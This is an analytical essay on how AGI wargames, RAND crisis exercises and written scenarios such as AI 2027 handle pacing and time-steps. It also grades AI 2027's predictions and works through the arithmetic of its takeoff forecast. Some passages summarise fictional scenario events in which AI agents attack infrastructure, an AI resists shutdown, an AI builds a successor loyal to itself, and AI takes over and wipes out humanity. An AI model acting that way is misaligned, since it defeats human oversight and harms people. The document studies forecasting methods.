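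That advice depends heavily on the game's timeline. Even a good campaign will fail if it needs five years to change the law and the game ends sooner. But some of the movement's failures had other causes. A mass campaign in Africa against a Chinese system for raising chickens made little difference because the meat was cheap and easy to get, and it is not clear that a slower timeline would have changed that. Several groups also lost their charitable status in a political crackdown. The organisers present the results as a starting point for thinking about strategy, not as a prediction.

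A 2026 game for a retreat run by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture-capital firm, has longer rounds. Five teams each submit one to three secret actions per round, and an AI game master works out what happens. According to the instructions, the game has six rounds of about six months each and covers mid-2026 to mid-2028. Six rounds of that length would take three years, but the dates span only two. To fit the dates, each round would have to last four months, and any given improvement per round would then happen 50 per cent faster in calendar time.

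*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's written version of Plan A from July 2026, is paced much more slowly, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. A game with three-month rounds would need 40 of them to cover those ten years, or 20 hours of play at half an hour a round. Fitting them into four hours would require 15-month turns, which are closer in length to the two-year turns of *Intelligence Rising* than to three months.

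An adjustable clock might be more useful than one that is always slow. *Intelligence Rising* and the AI Futures exercise already let players change the pace by agreeing to a pause or cutting off the supply of chips. In the Optimal China run, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power. After such an attack, the facilitator has to decide how much AI research slows down, and a quick guess could determine how the rest of the game goes.

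The AI Futures Project has published an estimate that could replace the guess. In its *Plan A* suggestions for further work, one team member estimates that cutting research computing power to a tenth would make the intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. A cut of that size would stretch the nine months before superintelligence in the standard exercise to four and a half years, with a range of about two and a half to six. Players would then have around 18 three-month rounds instead of three. That would be enough time to negotiate a treaty and see whether it held, but the rounds would take nine hours to play.

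## Crisis exercises that stop at a single moment

RAND's "Day After" exercises cover a single crisis and take place almost entirely in one meeting room, whereas *Intelligence Rising* and the AI Futures exercise cover months or years. An hour of play stands for roughly an hour of an official's working day, so the designers do not have to compress time. But a game that covers such a short period leaves little time for AI to improve or for governments to change.

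### From nuclear weapons to AGI

RAND first used the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises for the US Air Force, with more than 200 participants from government, Congress, the press and research organisations. Teams of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the president and wrote a decision memo at each of three steps. They started on "The Day Of" a critical change in the nuclear status quo, then moved to "The Day After" somebody had used a nuclear weapon. In the last step they went back to "The Day Before", months or years earlier, and considered which policies might prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

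The researchers considered a two-sided game, in which one group would play a new nuclear power. They rejected it partly because each game might unfold differently, making the participants' strategies hard to compare. Running such games would also have distracted them from watching the players. With a fixed crisis, every group responds to the same events.

### How a session works

The AGI version takes two hours, needs no preparation and works for 10 to 16 people. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe the steps:

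1. An expert briefs the players, who usually act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, on a crisis. They receive intelligence reports and public information, and can ask questions.
2. A facilitator, who plays the National Security Advisor, leads a discussion of aims and options. The players' imaginary staffs have already drafted some courses of action, and the group recommends one to the president.
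3. The clock jumps forward, and the expert presents new facts, which usually make things worse. The group discusses what to recommend now.
4. The facilitator asks the players to reassess their first response. In some sessions they also "backcast", which means working out what somebody could have done before the crisis to prevent it or soften it.

The scenario fixes how capable the AI has become, and both turns are written in advance. Unlike in *Intelligence Rising*, players cannot change how fast AI improves, and the second turn comes regardless of what they recommended in the first.

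The turns in Robot Insurgency are about one week of game time apart. The players first hear of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out, and that the agents are spreading worldwide and taking over factories. RAND's summaries of its other AGI exercises do not state an interval.

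If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 4 per cent in a week, so the main change between the turns is in what the players know. At one recommendation a week, they would give about 17 per doubling, far more than players with two-year turns could. But they give only two, so they never see a doubling.

A much bigger step takes place before play begins. RAND sets its exercises 12 to 18 months in the future, and capability would grow between 8-fold and 23-fold in that time at the same rate. Smith and colleagues explain that RAND chose a near date because AI is improving so rapidly. Yet players have to assume that technology and geopolitics have not changed much, except where the scenario states otherwise. The exercises therefore assign a fast pace to AI progress. The AI that causes the crisis is far more advanced than today's, while the departments, alliances and computer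 defences that confront it are the ones that exist now.

### Two Moonshots

The exercise most relevant to timing is Two Moonshots. RAND had run it six times when *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reported the results. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company has passed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and asks for direct government support.

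Neither piece of news shows how capable AI is, because a crash programme can miss its deadline and a company that wants government support has a reason to exaggerate. Participants therefore had to judge whether the technical claims were true before they could decide how quickly to act. They wanted the government to understand frontier AI better, at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies that build it.

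Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond to AGI, which in turn depended on what they meant by the term. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

An official's definition of AGI could change the timetable they expect. Smith and colleagues note that some people define AGI as AI that performs every intellectual task at least as well as a human, while others emphasise its ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. An official using the first definition could believe the company's claim and still expect departments to have a year or two to adapt, while one using the second would take the same claim to mean that takeoff was about to start.

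This finding supports the claim that conclusions depend on pace, but it also suggests that the format did not set the pace that mattered most. Everyone in a session heard the same briefings, including the 12-month Chinese deadline, but still disagreed about how much time was left. The scenario did not specify what would happen after AGI, so participants relied on their own expectations.

RAND's analysts compile these reports from notes of the discussions, so it is hard to tell which judgment came first. Somebody who already wanted to race China might have settled on a definition of AGI that left little time for anything else. Participants could also agree that the government had three months and still recommend opposite policies. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese AI or speed up American AI, while those who stressed safety were willing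 to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

### Deadlines that AI does not set

In Robot Insurgency, the deadline comes from an attack that is already under way. Participants wanted to coordinate with other countries, including China, but thought it would be difficult to set up channels in time, so they recommended creating a back channel beforehand. They also wanted plans for shutting down vulnerable systems and a way to quickly identify who was responsible for an attack. These are sensible preparations for an emergency that develops within a week, regardless of how fast AI capability is growing.

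In two of the four exercises, participants backcast to a time before the attack and discussed building shutdown switches into networked products. This brought up different problems, which are easy to skip when the attack is a week old. Participants raised concerns about security and civil rights, and asked whether the government could work with so many manufacturers.

In the Viral Uplift scenario, the spread of a disease sets the pace of events. Somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, which causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would give a government more time to react. If all AI progress stopped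 the day the pandemic started, the virus would still spread and the race for weapons could continue.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals exploit a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. In the second, an equally capable competitor appears that is "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and run it. The best AI does not improve between the turns, but AI this capable becomes more widely available. The government could put pressure on the first model's developer, but it has no similar leverage over people who run their own copies of the second.

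The officials lost time deciding whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They also found international negotiations too slow to help, and wanted thresholds and agreements in place beforehand. In this scenario, criminals adopt new AI quickly while governments struggle to agree on a response. A capability can therefore spread rapidly among criminals even when it spreads slowly through the ministries that have to stop them.

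### Does the format favour slow change or urgency?

Day After exercises arguably make change look slow. In them, the Principals Committee can always meet, its staff have prepared options, and the president is waiting for advice. AI does not improve while the officials talk. After two hours, participants might come to expect that government will keep working much as it does now, with AI as one more item on the agenda.

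Holding the AI's abilities fixed matters more the faster takeoff is. A week is less than 3 per cent of the nine months before superhuman AI in the AI Futures exercise, so ignoring a week of progress at that stage would make little difference. But at the 100-fold research speed in *AI 2027*, a week would produce almost two years' worth of ordinary research. The company in Two Moonshots could then build a far better AI before anybody carried out the officials' advice about the first one.

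The objection that these exercises leave institutions intact is weaker, because a scenario can damage them. In one Robot Insurgency exercise, participants pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, so the government could no longer rely on its normal ways of coordinating a response. RAND has also run 26 games about economic disruption, which *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) describes as dealing with a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse. Even so, players have to meet to discuss a collapse, and a scenario can't easily remove that meeting without ending the game.

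It can also be argued that the format favours urgency. Every session opens with something that has already gone wrong, and the second turn usually makes it worse. No group gets a scenario in which the alarming report is mistaken and the right decision is to do nothing. RAND's research questions add to this effect because they focus on which capabilities participants wished they had and which plans still need to be written, so the answers naturally form a list of things the government lacks. The length of that list does not measure how unprepared the government is.

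The case for urgency seems stronger where it concerns emergencies, but that doesn't show that the format makes people expect an intelligence explosion. The nuclear exercises of 1993 also opened with crises, and nobody expected nuclear weapons to start improving themselves. After dealing with the imagined use of those weapons, many participants concluded that policy should focus on preventing such situations. Their exercise ended with "The Day Before", in which they considered policies adopted months or years before the crisis. Only some of the AGI sessions have a similar step, so how urgent the advice sounds may depend partly on whether the organisers leave time for it.

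The exercises also give some reason to doubt that national-security formats set a slow pace. A scenario that puts a plausible claim of AGI 12 to 18 months away is faster than the median forecasts of several people who wrote *AI 2027*. The exercises leave out the few years after that claim, which the two camps disagree about most.

### Why RAND uses it

In making RAND's case for the format, Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects could be so large, and their form so hard to predict, that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop in response to crises and specific incidents. The government can still prepare for those, and running a game to find out what it would need takes few resources. Rich Girven of RAND described the goal in October 2025 as "not prediction but preparedness".

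Because the exercises are short, many people can take part. Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. Some players have done this kind of work in government, which is rare in AGI games. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency exercises, including all 11 in the last. They can judge better than students or AI researchers what a department could do in a week.

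But the argument for learning through crises also assumes a particular pace. AI has to move too fast for governments to legislate ahead of it, yet slowly enough for them to survive one incident and apply the lesson to the next. That could well happen if takeoff lasts several years. If it lasts a few months, officials may have little influence after the first serious crisis, so a measure that prevented that crisis would be worth more than a plan for responding to it.

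### What happens after the meeting

Girven writes that the question in the exercises is whether "human institutions learn faster than the technologies they build". This cannot be answered in a single meeting, because the AI stays at the level the writers chose and the institutions end the session with the same staff, budgets and laws they had at the start.

Stopping at a single moment hides the effects of decisions that might drive an intelligence explosion. Participants in Two Moonshots often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations to remove the bottlenecks that hold back AI companies. They also suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. The exercise ends before the players can see what would happen if the president agreed. The extra resources might speed up AI research a great deal or hardly at all, and China might respond by spending another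 US$200 billion.

Stopping at a single moment hides institutional diffusion just as much. The European officials reasonably wanted independent experts who could evaluate AI risks. A real government would have to find the money, hire people whom AI companies also want, give them access to the models and persuade ministers to listen to them. That could take six months or five years, but in the exercise it takes only as long as proposing it.

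RAND could study both without giving up the two-hour format. It already plans to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a way to attribute the attack quickly, to see which capabilities help. It could vary timing in the same way. In Two Moonshots, it could tell half the groups that China will match the American company in three months, and the other half that this will take three years. If everything else stayed the same and the two halves gave different advice, the timing would be the likely reason. At about 50 sessions a year, RAND could run enough of them to tell a real difference from chance variation between groups.

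To see what happens to the players' advice, RAND could bring them back for a second session set a year later. The facilitator would tell them which of their recommendations Congress had funded and which agencies were still recruiting, then brief them on how the AI had improved in the meantime.

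## Time-steps in written scenarios

RAND's exercises stay within one crisis partly because officials can spare only two hours. A written scenario has no players, so its author can cover years and decide how much time passes between entries. In *AI 2027*, the time between entries shrinks from about four months to one month, then grows to a year.

The AI Futures Project wrote the story one period at a time. The team began with the months up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until it reached an ending, in which AI wipes out humanity. It then discarded the draft and repeated the process. The team says it wasn't aiming for any particular ending. It wrote the more hopeful "slowdown" branch differently, by looking for the most likely route from October 2027 to an outcome in which humans stay in control.

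The table lists every entry up to the takeover ending. Where the story gives the speed of AI-assisted research, the last column shows that speed multiplied by the length of the entry. This is roughly how long human researchers alone would have needed to make the same progress in algorithms.

| Entry | Length | Main event | Human-only research time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid 2025 | about 4 months | AI agents appear, useful but unreliable | – |
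| Late 2025 | about 4 months | The leading US company builds record data centres | – |
| Early 2026 | about 4 months | AI speeds up the company's research by half | 6 months |
| Mid 2026 | about 4 months | China starts to centralise its AI research | – |
| Late 2026 | about 4 months | AI takes some jobs | up to 8 months |
| January 2027 | 1 month | A new AI triples the speed of research | 3 months |
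| February 2027 | 1 month | China steals that AI | – |
| March 2027 | 1 month | The company builds a superhuman coder | 4 months |
| April 2027 | 1 month | Its safety team tries to align the coder | – |
| May 2027 | 1 month | The President's advisers agree that AGI is near | – |
| June 2027 | 1 month | AIs do most of the research | 10 months |
| July 2027 | 1 month | The company sells a cheaper version to the public | – |
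| August 2027 | 1 month | The White House prepares for an arms race | 25 months |
| September 2027 | 1 month | An AI surpasses all human AI researchers | 50 months |
| October 2027 | 1 month | A leaked memo leads to government oversight | – |
| November 2027 | 1 month | The AI builds a successor loyal to itself | – |
| December 2027 | 1 month | The successor advises senior officials | – |
| 2028 | 1 year | AI directs a growing robot economy | – |
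| 2029 | 1 year | The American and Chinese AIs make a sham peace | – |
| 2030 | 1 year | AI wipes out humanity | – |

### Why the entries get shorter

The figures in the last column drop and then rise sharply. They would stay about the same if the entries shortened just enough to keep up with AI. Between late 2026 and January 2027, research goes from twice to three times its ordinary speed, but the entries become a quarter as long, so an entry in early 2027 covers less AI progress than one in late 2026. By June an entry covers slightly more than the late 2026 one, and by September about six times as much. To cover eight months of ordinary research each time, an entry would have to last about 12 weeks in January and five days in September.

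In the story, better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its usual speed. Including this growth makes the swings smaller, but the pattern is much the same.

The yearly entries fit the speed of AI even less well. The AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" says that by mid-2028 "a century has passed" inside the collective of AIs in six months, yet it gives the whole of 2028 a single entry. Human decisions explain the length of the steps better. During 2027 the President, the company's leaders and the Chinese government can still change what happens, and many of the monthly entries depend on something one of them does or fails to do. The entries become yearly after December 2027, which "AI 2027" describes as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

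*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later story from the AI Futures Project, comes close to a controlled comparison with *AI 2027*. It deliberately keeps the same timeline but adds two strong American competitors and an AI that resists shutdown. It covers January to April 2027 in one entry, where *AI 2027* has four, and splits October into two. Since the timeline is the same, the time-steps must differ mainly because of the plot.

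AI 2027 could have used equal four-month steps throughout. That would have taken 17 entries instead of 20, and would still have put the superhuman coder (March), the superhuman AI researcher (August) and superintelligence (December) in separate entries. But 2027 would have had three entries instead of 12, and 2028 to 2030 nine instead of three. More than half the story would have taken place after humans had lost control. It would have included far more about factories, robots and special economic zones, and far less about what the White House might have done.

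Equal yearly steps would make the takeoff look more abrupt. The entry for 2027 would open with an AI almost as good as the best human research engineers and close with one much better than the best humans at everything. Readers would have to accept that whole change at once. Monthly entries divide the same takeoff into steps that are easier to follow and perhaps easier to believe.

The monthly headings in *AI 2027* give the most precise dates to the part of the forecast that the team trusted least. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI's own contribution to research bends those trends upwards, which the team considers much harder to predict. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* cites co-author Eli Lifland's estimate of how long it would take to make a superhuman coder cheap and fast enough. His 80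 per cent range ran from one month to four years, which the heading "March 2027" doesn't show.

The same review calls the story "more like a backwards rationalisation" of how a singularity could happen. That doesn't match the team's account of writing forwards, although the writers knew how the first draft ended when they wrote the second.

Writing forwards also has a problem, because likely steps can add up to an unlikely story. If each of the 20 entries had a 90 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 12 per cent chance of being right. Picking the most likely next step each time may not even produce the most likely story. Suppose a writer gives development A a 60 per cent chance and B a 40 per cent chance. A could continue in three equally likely ways, while B has a 90 per cent chance of continuing in one particular way. The writer would pick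 A and end up with a story that has a 20 per cent chance of happening, even though the story that runs through B has a 36 per cent chance.

This method does not particularly favour fast stories. It would produce a story that was too slow if the likeliest next step were always a small delay. But each period starts from the AI developed in the previous one, so an early mistake about speed affects everything that follows.

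### What a larger step reveals and hides

Step size also affects how easily a reader can spot the author's assumption about pace. The table compares a quantity that doubles every six months with one that doubles every year.

| Time between entries | Growth per entry, doubling every six months | Growth per entry, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.12-fold | 1.06-fold |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 2-fold |
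| 5 years | 1,024-fold | 32-fold |

If two quantities start out equal and one doubles each year relative to the other, it is only 6 per cent ahead after one month but 32 times as large after five years. Few readers would notice a 6 per cent difference in a description of what an AI can do, so an author who writes monthly entries can assume a very fast pace without any single entry looking implausible. In a five-year snapshot, readers see the full size of the assumption at once.

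Like any snapshot, the scenario doesn't show the events that led up to it. Yearly entries would show whether the growth was steady or came mostly in the fifth year. Readers would need monthly entries to find out whether a government had any warning during that year.

Each monthly entry has to report something new, so the format is poorly suited to slow processes, such as an armed force taking three years to buy and install a new system. *AI 2027* mentions the slowness of Pentagon procurement once, in half a sentence in its late 2026 entry. A snapshot of 2030 can include the finished system without showing how it got through procurement.

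### Snapshots of 2030

Governments and think tanks often prefer to describe a chosen year. *AI National Security Scenarios*, for example, describes 2030. It came out of a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa that Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation ran with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. About 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry took part.

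Pace is one of the three variables behind *AI National Security Scenarios*. It has five settings:

- **Stall:** AI in 2030 is barely better than today's.
- **Plateau:** AI improves significantly, then slows in some key areas.
- **Fast:** rapid progress continues.
- **Accelerating:** progress speeds up, perhaps because AI automates AI research, and reaches AGI by 2030.
- **Exponential:** many AGIs work in parallel and produce superintelligence.

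This horizon leaves ample time for an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence exists by 2030 in three of the workshop's five scenarios. The workshop distinguishes these three by how many superintelligences there are and whether anyone can control them, not by how quickly they arrived.

This affects the advice, because a superintelligence that emerged gradually over four years and one that appeared within a few weeks in 2029 would belong to the same scenario. The report recommends international cooperation in all three scenarios. Governments would have years to arrange it if superintelligence emerged gradually, but if it appeared suddenly, they would need an agreement before they knew it was necessary. The report also warns that AGI or superintelligence might be only one or two years away, so its snapshot could show the world well after the most urgent decisions.

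Even if AI capabilities had frozen in 2026, the authors would still expect unprecedented change over the following years as people put existing systems to use.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) chose its scenarios the way snapshot scenarios are chosen, but wrote them as dated stories. It used morphological analysis, which starts from a list of factors and combines them in every possible way. CFG's nine yes-or-no factors gave 512 combinations. It discarded the inconsistent, implausible and irrelevant ones and grouped the rest. The UK Government Office for Science had used a similar method for its own 2030 scenarios, which came out while CFG was working on its scenarios.

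Pace enters mainly through one of the nine factors, whether AI can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. A threefold speed-up and a fiftyfold one both count as "yes". CFG considered a separate factor for a sudden takeoff, in which a company goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this out because it thought the main effect would be a higher risk of misaligned AI. But the speed of that jump would also determine whether a government had time to respond.

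CFG also ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China in any world without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not give AI such priority. This is a reasonable guess, but it means an intense race can appear only in the fast scenarios. A reader who finds those scenarios more dangerous will have a hard time telling how much of the danger comes from speed and how much from rivalry.

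CFG's *The future of AI* presents the results as dated stories that range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. In the slowest, "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data and progress levels off. The story splits into two endings in mid-2027. In the calm ending, a huge training run disappoints, investors flee, and one entry covers everything up to early 2029. In the turbulent ending, the run succeeds, hackers later strip the safeguards from a similar model that anyone can download, and five entries cover roughly the same period.

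Like *AI 2027*, CFG's "Plateau" uses shorter time-steps when more is going wrong, even though its story has no intelligence explosion. It also shows that a scenario can date its events without moving quickly.

### *AI 2027* against events

Readers can start checking a scenario with dated events within months, rather than waiting until 2030 as they would for a snapshot of that year. *AI 2027* gives this as one reason for making its predictions so concrete.

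The authors published their first grades in February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. On the measures they could put numbers to, reality had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Most of the other predictions were on time. Some results were:

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
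|---|---|---|
| Top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months between the top US companies |

The mean pace is 75 per cent if each prediction counts equally. The paper averages by category instead, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

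In their most recent grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean AI had sped up, because they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the slowest.

They considered the early 2026 entry, "Coding Automation", to be "very on-point". The next one, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. China's best models seemed to be about as far behind as in the story, but there was no sign that Beijing had merged the country's AI projects. The leading American companies also had weaker security than in the story. The largest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI. The survey the authors had chosen showed no increase.

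Outside assessments have also been broadly favourable, though not all are fully independent. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found at the end of September 2025 that the predictions for August had essentially come true, about a month late. August was roughly five months after the scenario's publication, so a one-month delay means events moved at a little over 80 per cent of the predicted pace. FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters had contributed slower estimates to the project and found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

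In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Todd relies on the *AI 2027* authors' own grading for the overall pace but checks revenue separately. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Inference Magazine had called the scenario's revenue forecasts ungrounded, and so far they have been too low.

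High revenue suggests that customers are adopting AI faster than the story assumed, even though AI research has sped up less. This is evidence against the view that the story would fail because businesses would be slow to buy AI. The story also missed some technical progress. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, but the story's entries for that year include nothing similar.

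Progress looks much further behind the story on one measure, the length of task that AI can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, tracks the longest tasks that AI can complete at least 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that AI on the story's path would manage tasks of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Todd had forecast six hours and thought in October that this was on track. The gap is about 20-fold, and would take another 17 months to close if task length doubled every four months. Lifland and Kokotajlo now give this measure less weight because they aren't sure what length of task would correspond to fully automated coding.

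An average pace therefore hides large differences between measures. Slowing the whole scenario to that pace would also keep its events in the same order, but revenue has run ahead of the scenario, research speed has lagged behind it, and the Chinese centralisation hasn't happened. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows 53 of the predictions, reports a pattern of "risks before capabilities".

Lifland and colleagues lengthen the story's timeline to account for slower progress, with some adjustments. In the story, an automated coder arrives in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 per cent of the story's pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. They accordingly say mid-2027, and Kokotajlo brought a forecast based on other methods forward by one month to take this into account.

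Stretching the takeoff is harder to justify. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65 per cent of the story's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff. But the takeoff depends on how well AI can do research by itself, while progress in 2025 and 2026 came mostly from people and bigger data centres. A company could be a year late in automating its coding and then improve its AI faster than in the story, or hardly at all.

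At 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace, the real world in early December 2026 has reached a point between June and October 2026 in the story. So far, only the four-month entries can be checked against real events, and those entries mostly extend existing trends. If the same pace continues, the automated coder will arrive between March and October 2027, and nobody can start checking the monthly entries until then.

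## The progress multiplier in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Until somebody builds an automated coder, the main support for the fast takeoff in *AI 2027* is a calculation in *Takeoff Forecast*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published alongside their story. *Takeoff Forecast* assumes, as the story does, that the leading company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027, and estimates how long the company would then need to reach superintelligence. The median estimate is about a year. The calculation is simple enough that readers can redo it by hand and find out which inputs that estimate depends on.

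### Four milestones

The forecast divides the takeoff into three gaps between four milestones:

- **Superhuman coder:** an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the company's best programmer, but 30 times faster. Using 5 per cent of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has human researchers.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** an AI that does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. The job includes "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results.
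- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** an AI whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. The scale is multiplicative, so if the best researcher is three times as good as the median, this AI is nine times as good as the best.
- **Artificial superintelligence:** an AI with a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

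Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the human-only time for each gap and the progress multiplier at each milestone. The multiplier counts only improvements in the company's algorithms, and both estimates assume that the company gets no additional computing power.

The human-only times already account for research getting harder as people use up the easy ideas. The multiplier compares AI-assisted and unassisted researchers who face the same remaining ideas. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that this is why the forecast can divide the human-only times by the multiplier.

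### The arithmetic

If the multiplier stayed at 5 throughout the first gap, four years of human research would take 0.8 years. The same calculation for the other gaps brings the total to 1.9 years. But the AI improves between milestones, so Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier grow exponentially from one milestone's value to the next.

Suppose that a gap contains *H* years of human-only research, and that the multiplier grows from *a* to *b* by the same percentage for each year of that research completed. The time needed is then:

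**calendar time = H × (1 − a/b) ÷ (a × ln(b/a))**

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. In the first gap, the multiplier grows from 5 to 25 over four years of research, so the calendar time is 4 × 0.8 ÷ (5 × 1.61), or 0.40 years.

| Gap | Median human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time from the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
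| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The formula is a reconstruction that uses only the medians of the human-only times, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a simulation that drew those times from ranges. The formula makes the first gap slightly too long because it omits the 15 per cent chance they gave that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, which would make the gap zero. Including that chance lowers the median to 0.34 years and puts the 90th percentile within about 0.01 years of the published 0.95.

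The multiplier must have grown with research progress, as in the formula. The published description's phrase "over time" could mean calendar time, but then the second and third gaps would last 0.19 and 0.11 years, well below the published figures.

For the second gap, the published text puts the 90th percentile at 56 years, but the formula puts it at about six. The published figure is probably missing a decimal point, because the same document gives a 90 per cent chance that the company will have crossed this gap by 2034, which could not be true if the figure were 56 years.

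The first gap contains the least human-only research, 3 per cent of the total, but takes the most calendar time, nearly half, because the multiplier is still low. The last gap contains 81 per cent of the research and takes about 58 days. The length of the takeoff therefore depends heavily on how much the first superhuman coders speed up research. The AI Futures Project's newer model also includes the time needed to train improved AIs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

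The published median date for superintelligence is April 2028, later than the December 2027 date given by adding up the three published medians, which total 0.76 years. The median for the total is longer than the sum of the medians because each gap has some chance of lasting for years or decades, and one long gap is enough to make the whole takeoff slow. On AXRP, Lifland gives a more extreme example from a later forecast, in which the median dates for two milestones are three years apart although the median time between them is about 1.25 years.

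A story that gives every step its typical length will end sooner than its author's median forecast. *AI 2027* reaches superintelligence in December 2027, four months before the median in its supplement.

### Why the multiplier has to rise

The three gaps add up to 118 years of human-only research. The table shows how long the company would take to complete it, depending on where the multiplier stopped rising.

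| Multiplier | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Stays at 5 | 24 years |
| Rises to 25, then stops | 5 years |
| Rises to 250, then stops | 1.1 years |
| Rises to 2,000 | 0.85 years |

If a company built a superhuman coder in March 2027 but its AIs never sped up research more than fivefold, it would reach superintelligence around the end of 2050. That is fast by the standards of human research, but it would leave governments time for several rounds of legislation. The forecast predicts an intelligence explosion because the multiplier rises, and most of the effect comes before it reaches 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the story would be basically the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000, and the formula supports this, since levelling off there would add only a few days.

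The rise from 25 to 250 matters much more and requires AIs to become far better than the best humans at choosing experiments. Critics of fast takeoff sometimes apply Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when part of it stays slow. If researchers spend a tenth of their time on a task that AI cannot speed up, research can get at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this limit holds only if the AI does the same research as before. An AI that chose experiments ten times as valuable would make progress ten times as fast, even if each experiment took just as long to run.

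The reasoning in the reply is sound, but it assumes that much better experiments exist and that an AI can find them in advance. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the best researchers are already far better at choosing experiments than typical ones, with no sign of a ceiling, and that the best human is unlikely to be close to the limit of what is possible. They call part of this argument "hand-wavy". One researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) disagreed, and thought that many people already excel at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get.

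### Where the multipliers came from

The factors of 30 in the definitions are assumptions about what counts as a milestone. A workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast does 900 times as much work, so the multiplier must be substantial as soon as the company reaches the first milestone. An AI that matched the best programmer at ordinary speed would not qualify. The company would first have to make it faster and cheaper to run, and that time would count as part of the period before takeoff. With a looser definition, the takeoff would start earlier and last longer, even if the date of every event stayed the same.

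Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the forecast's speed-ups came from "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities" and from asking AI researchers.

The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 came from the armchair. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that programming would go about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. They then listed ways in which almost free programming could get more out of those chips:

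| Effect | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving most of the chips to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 times |
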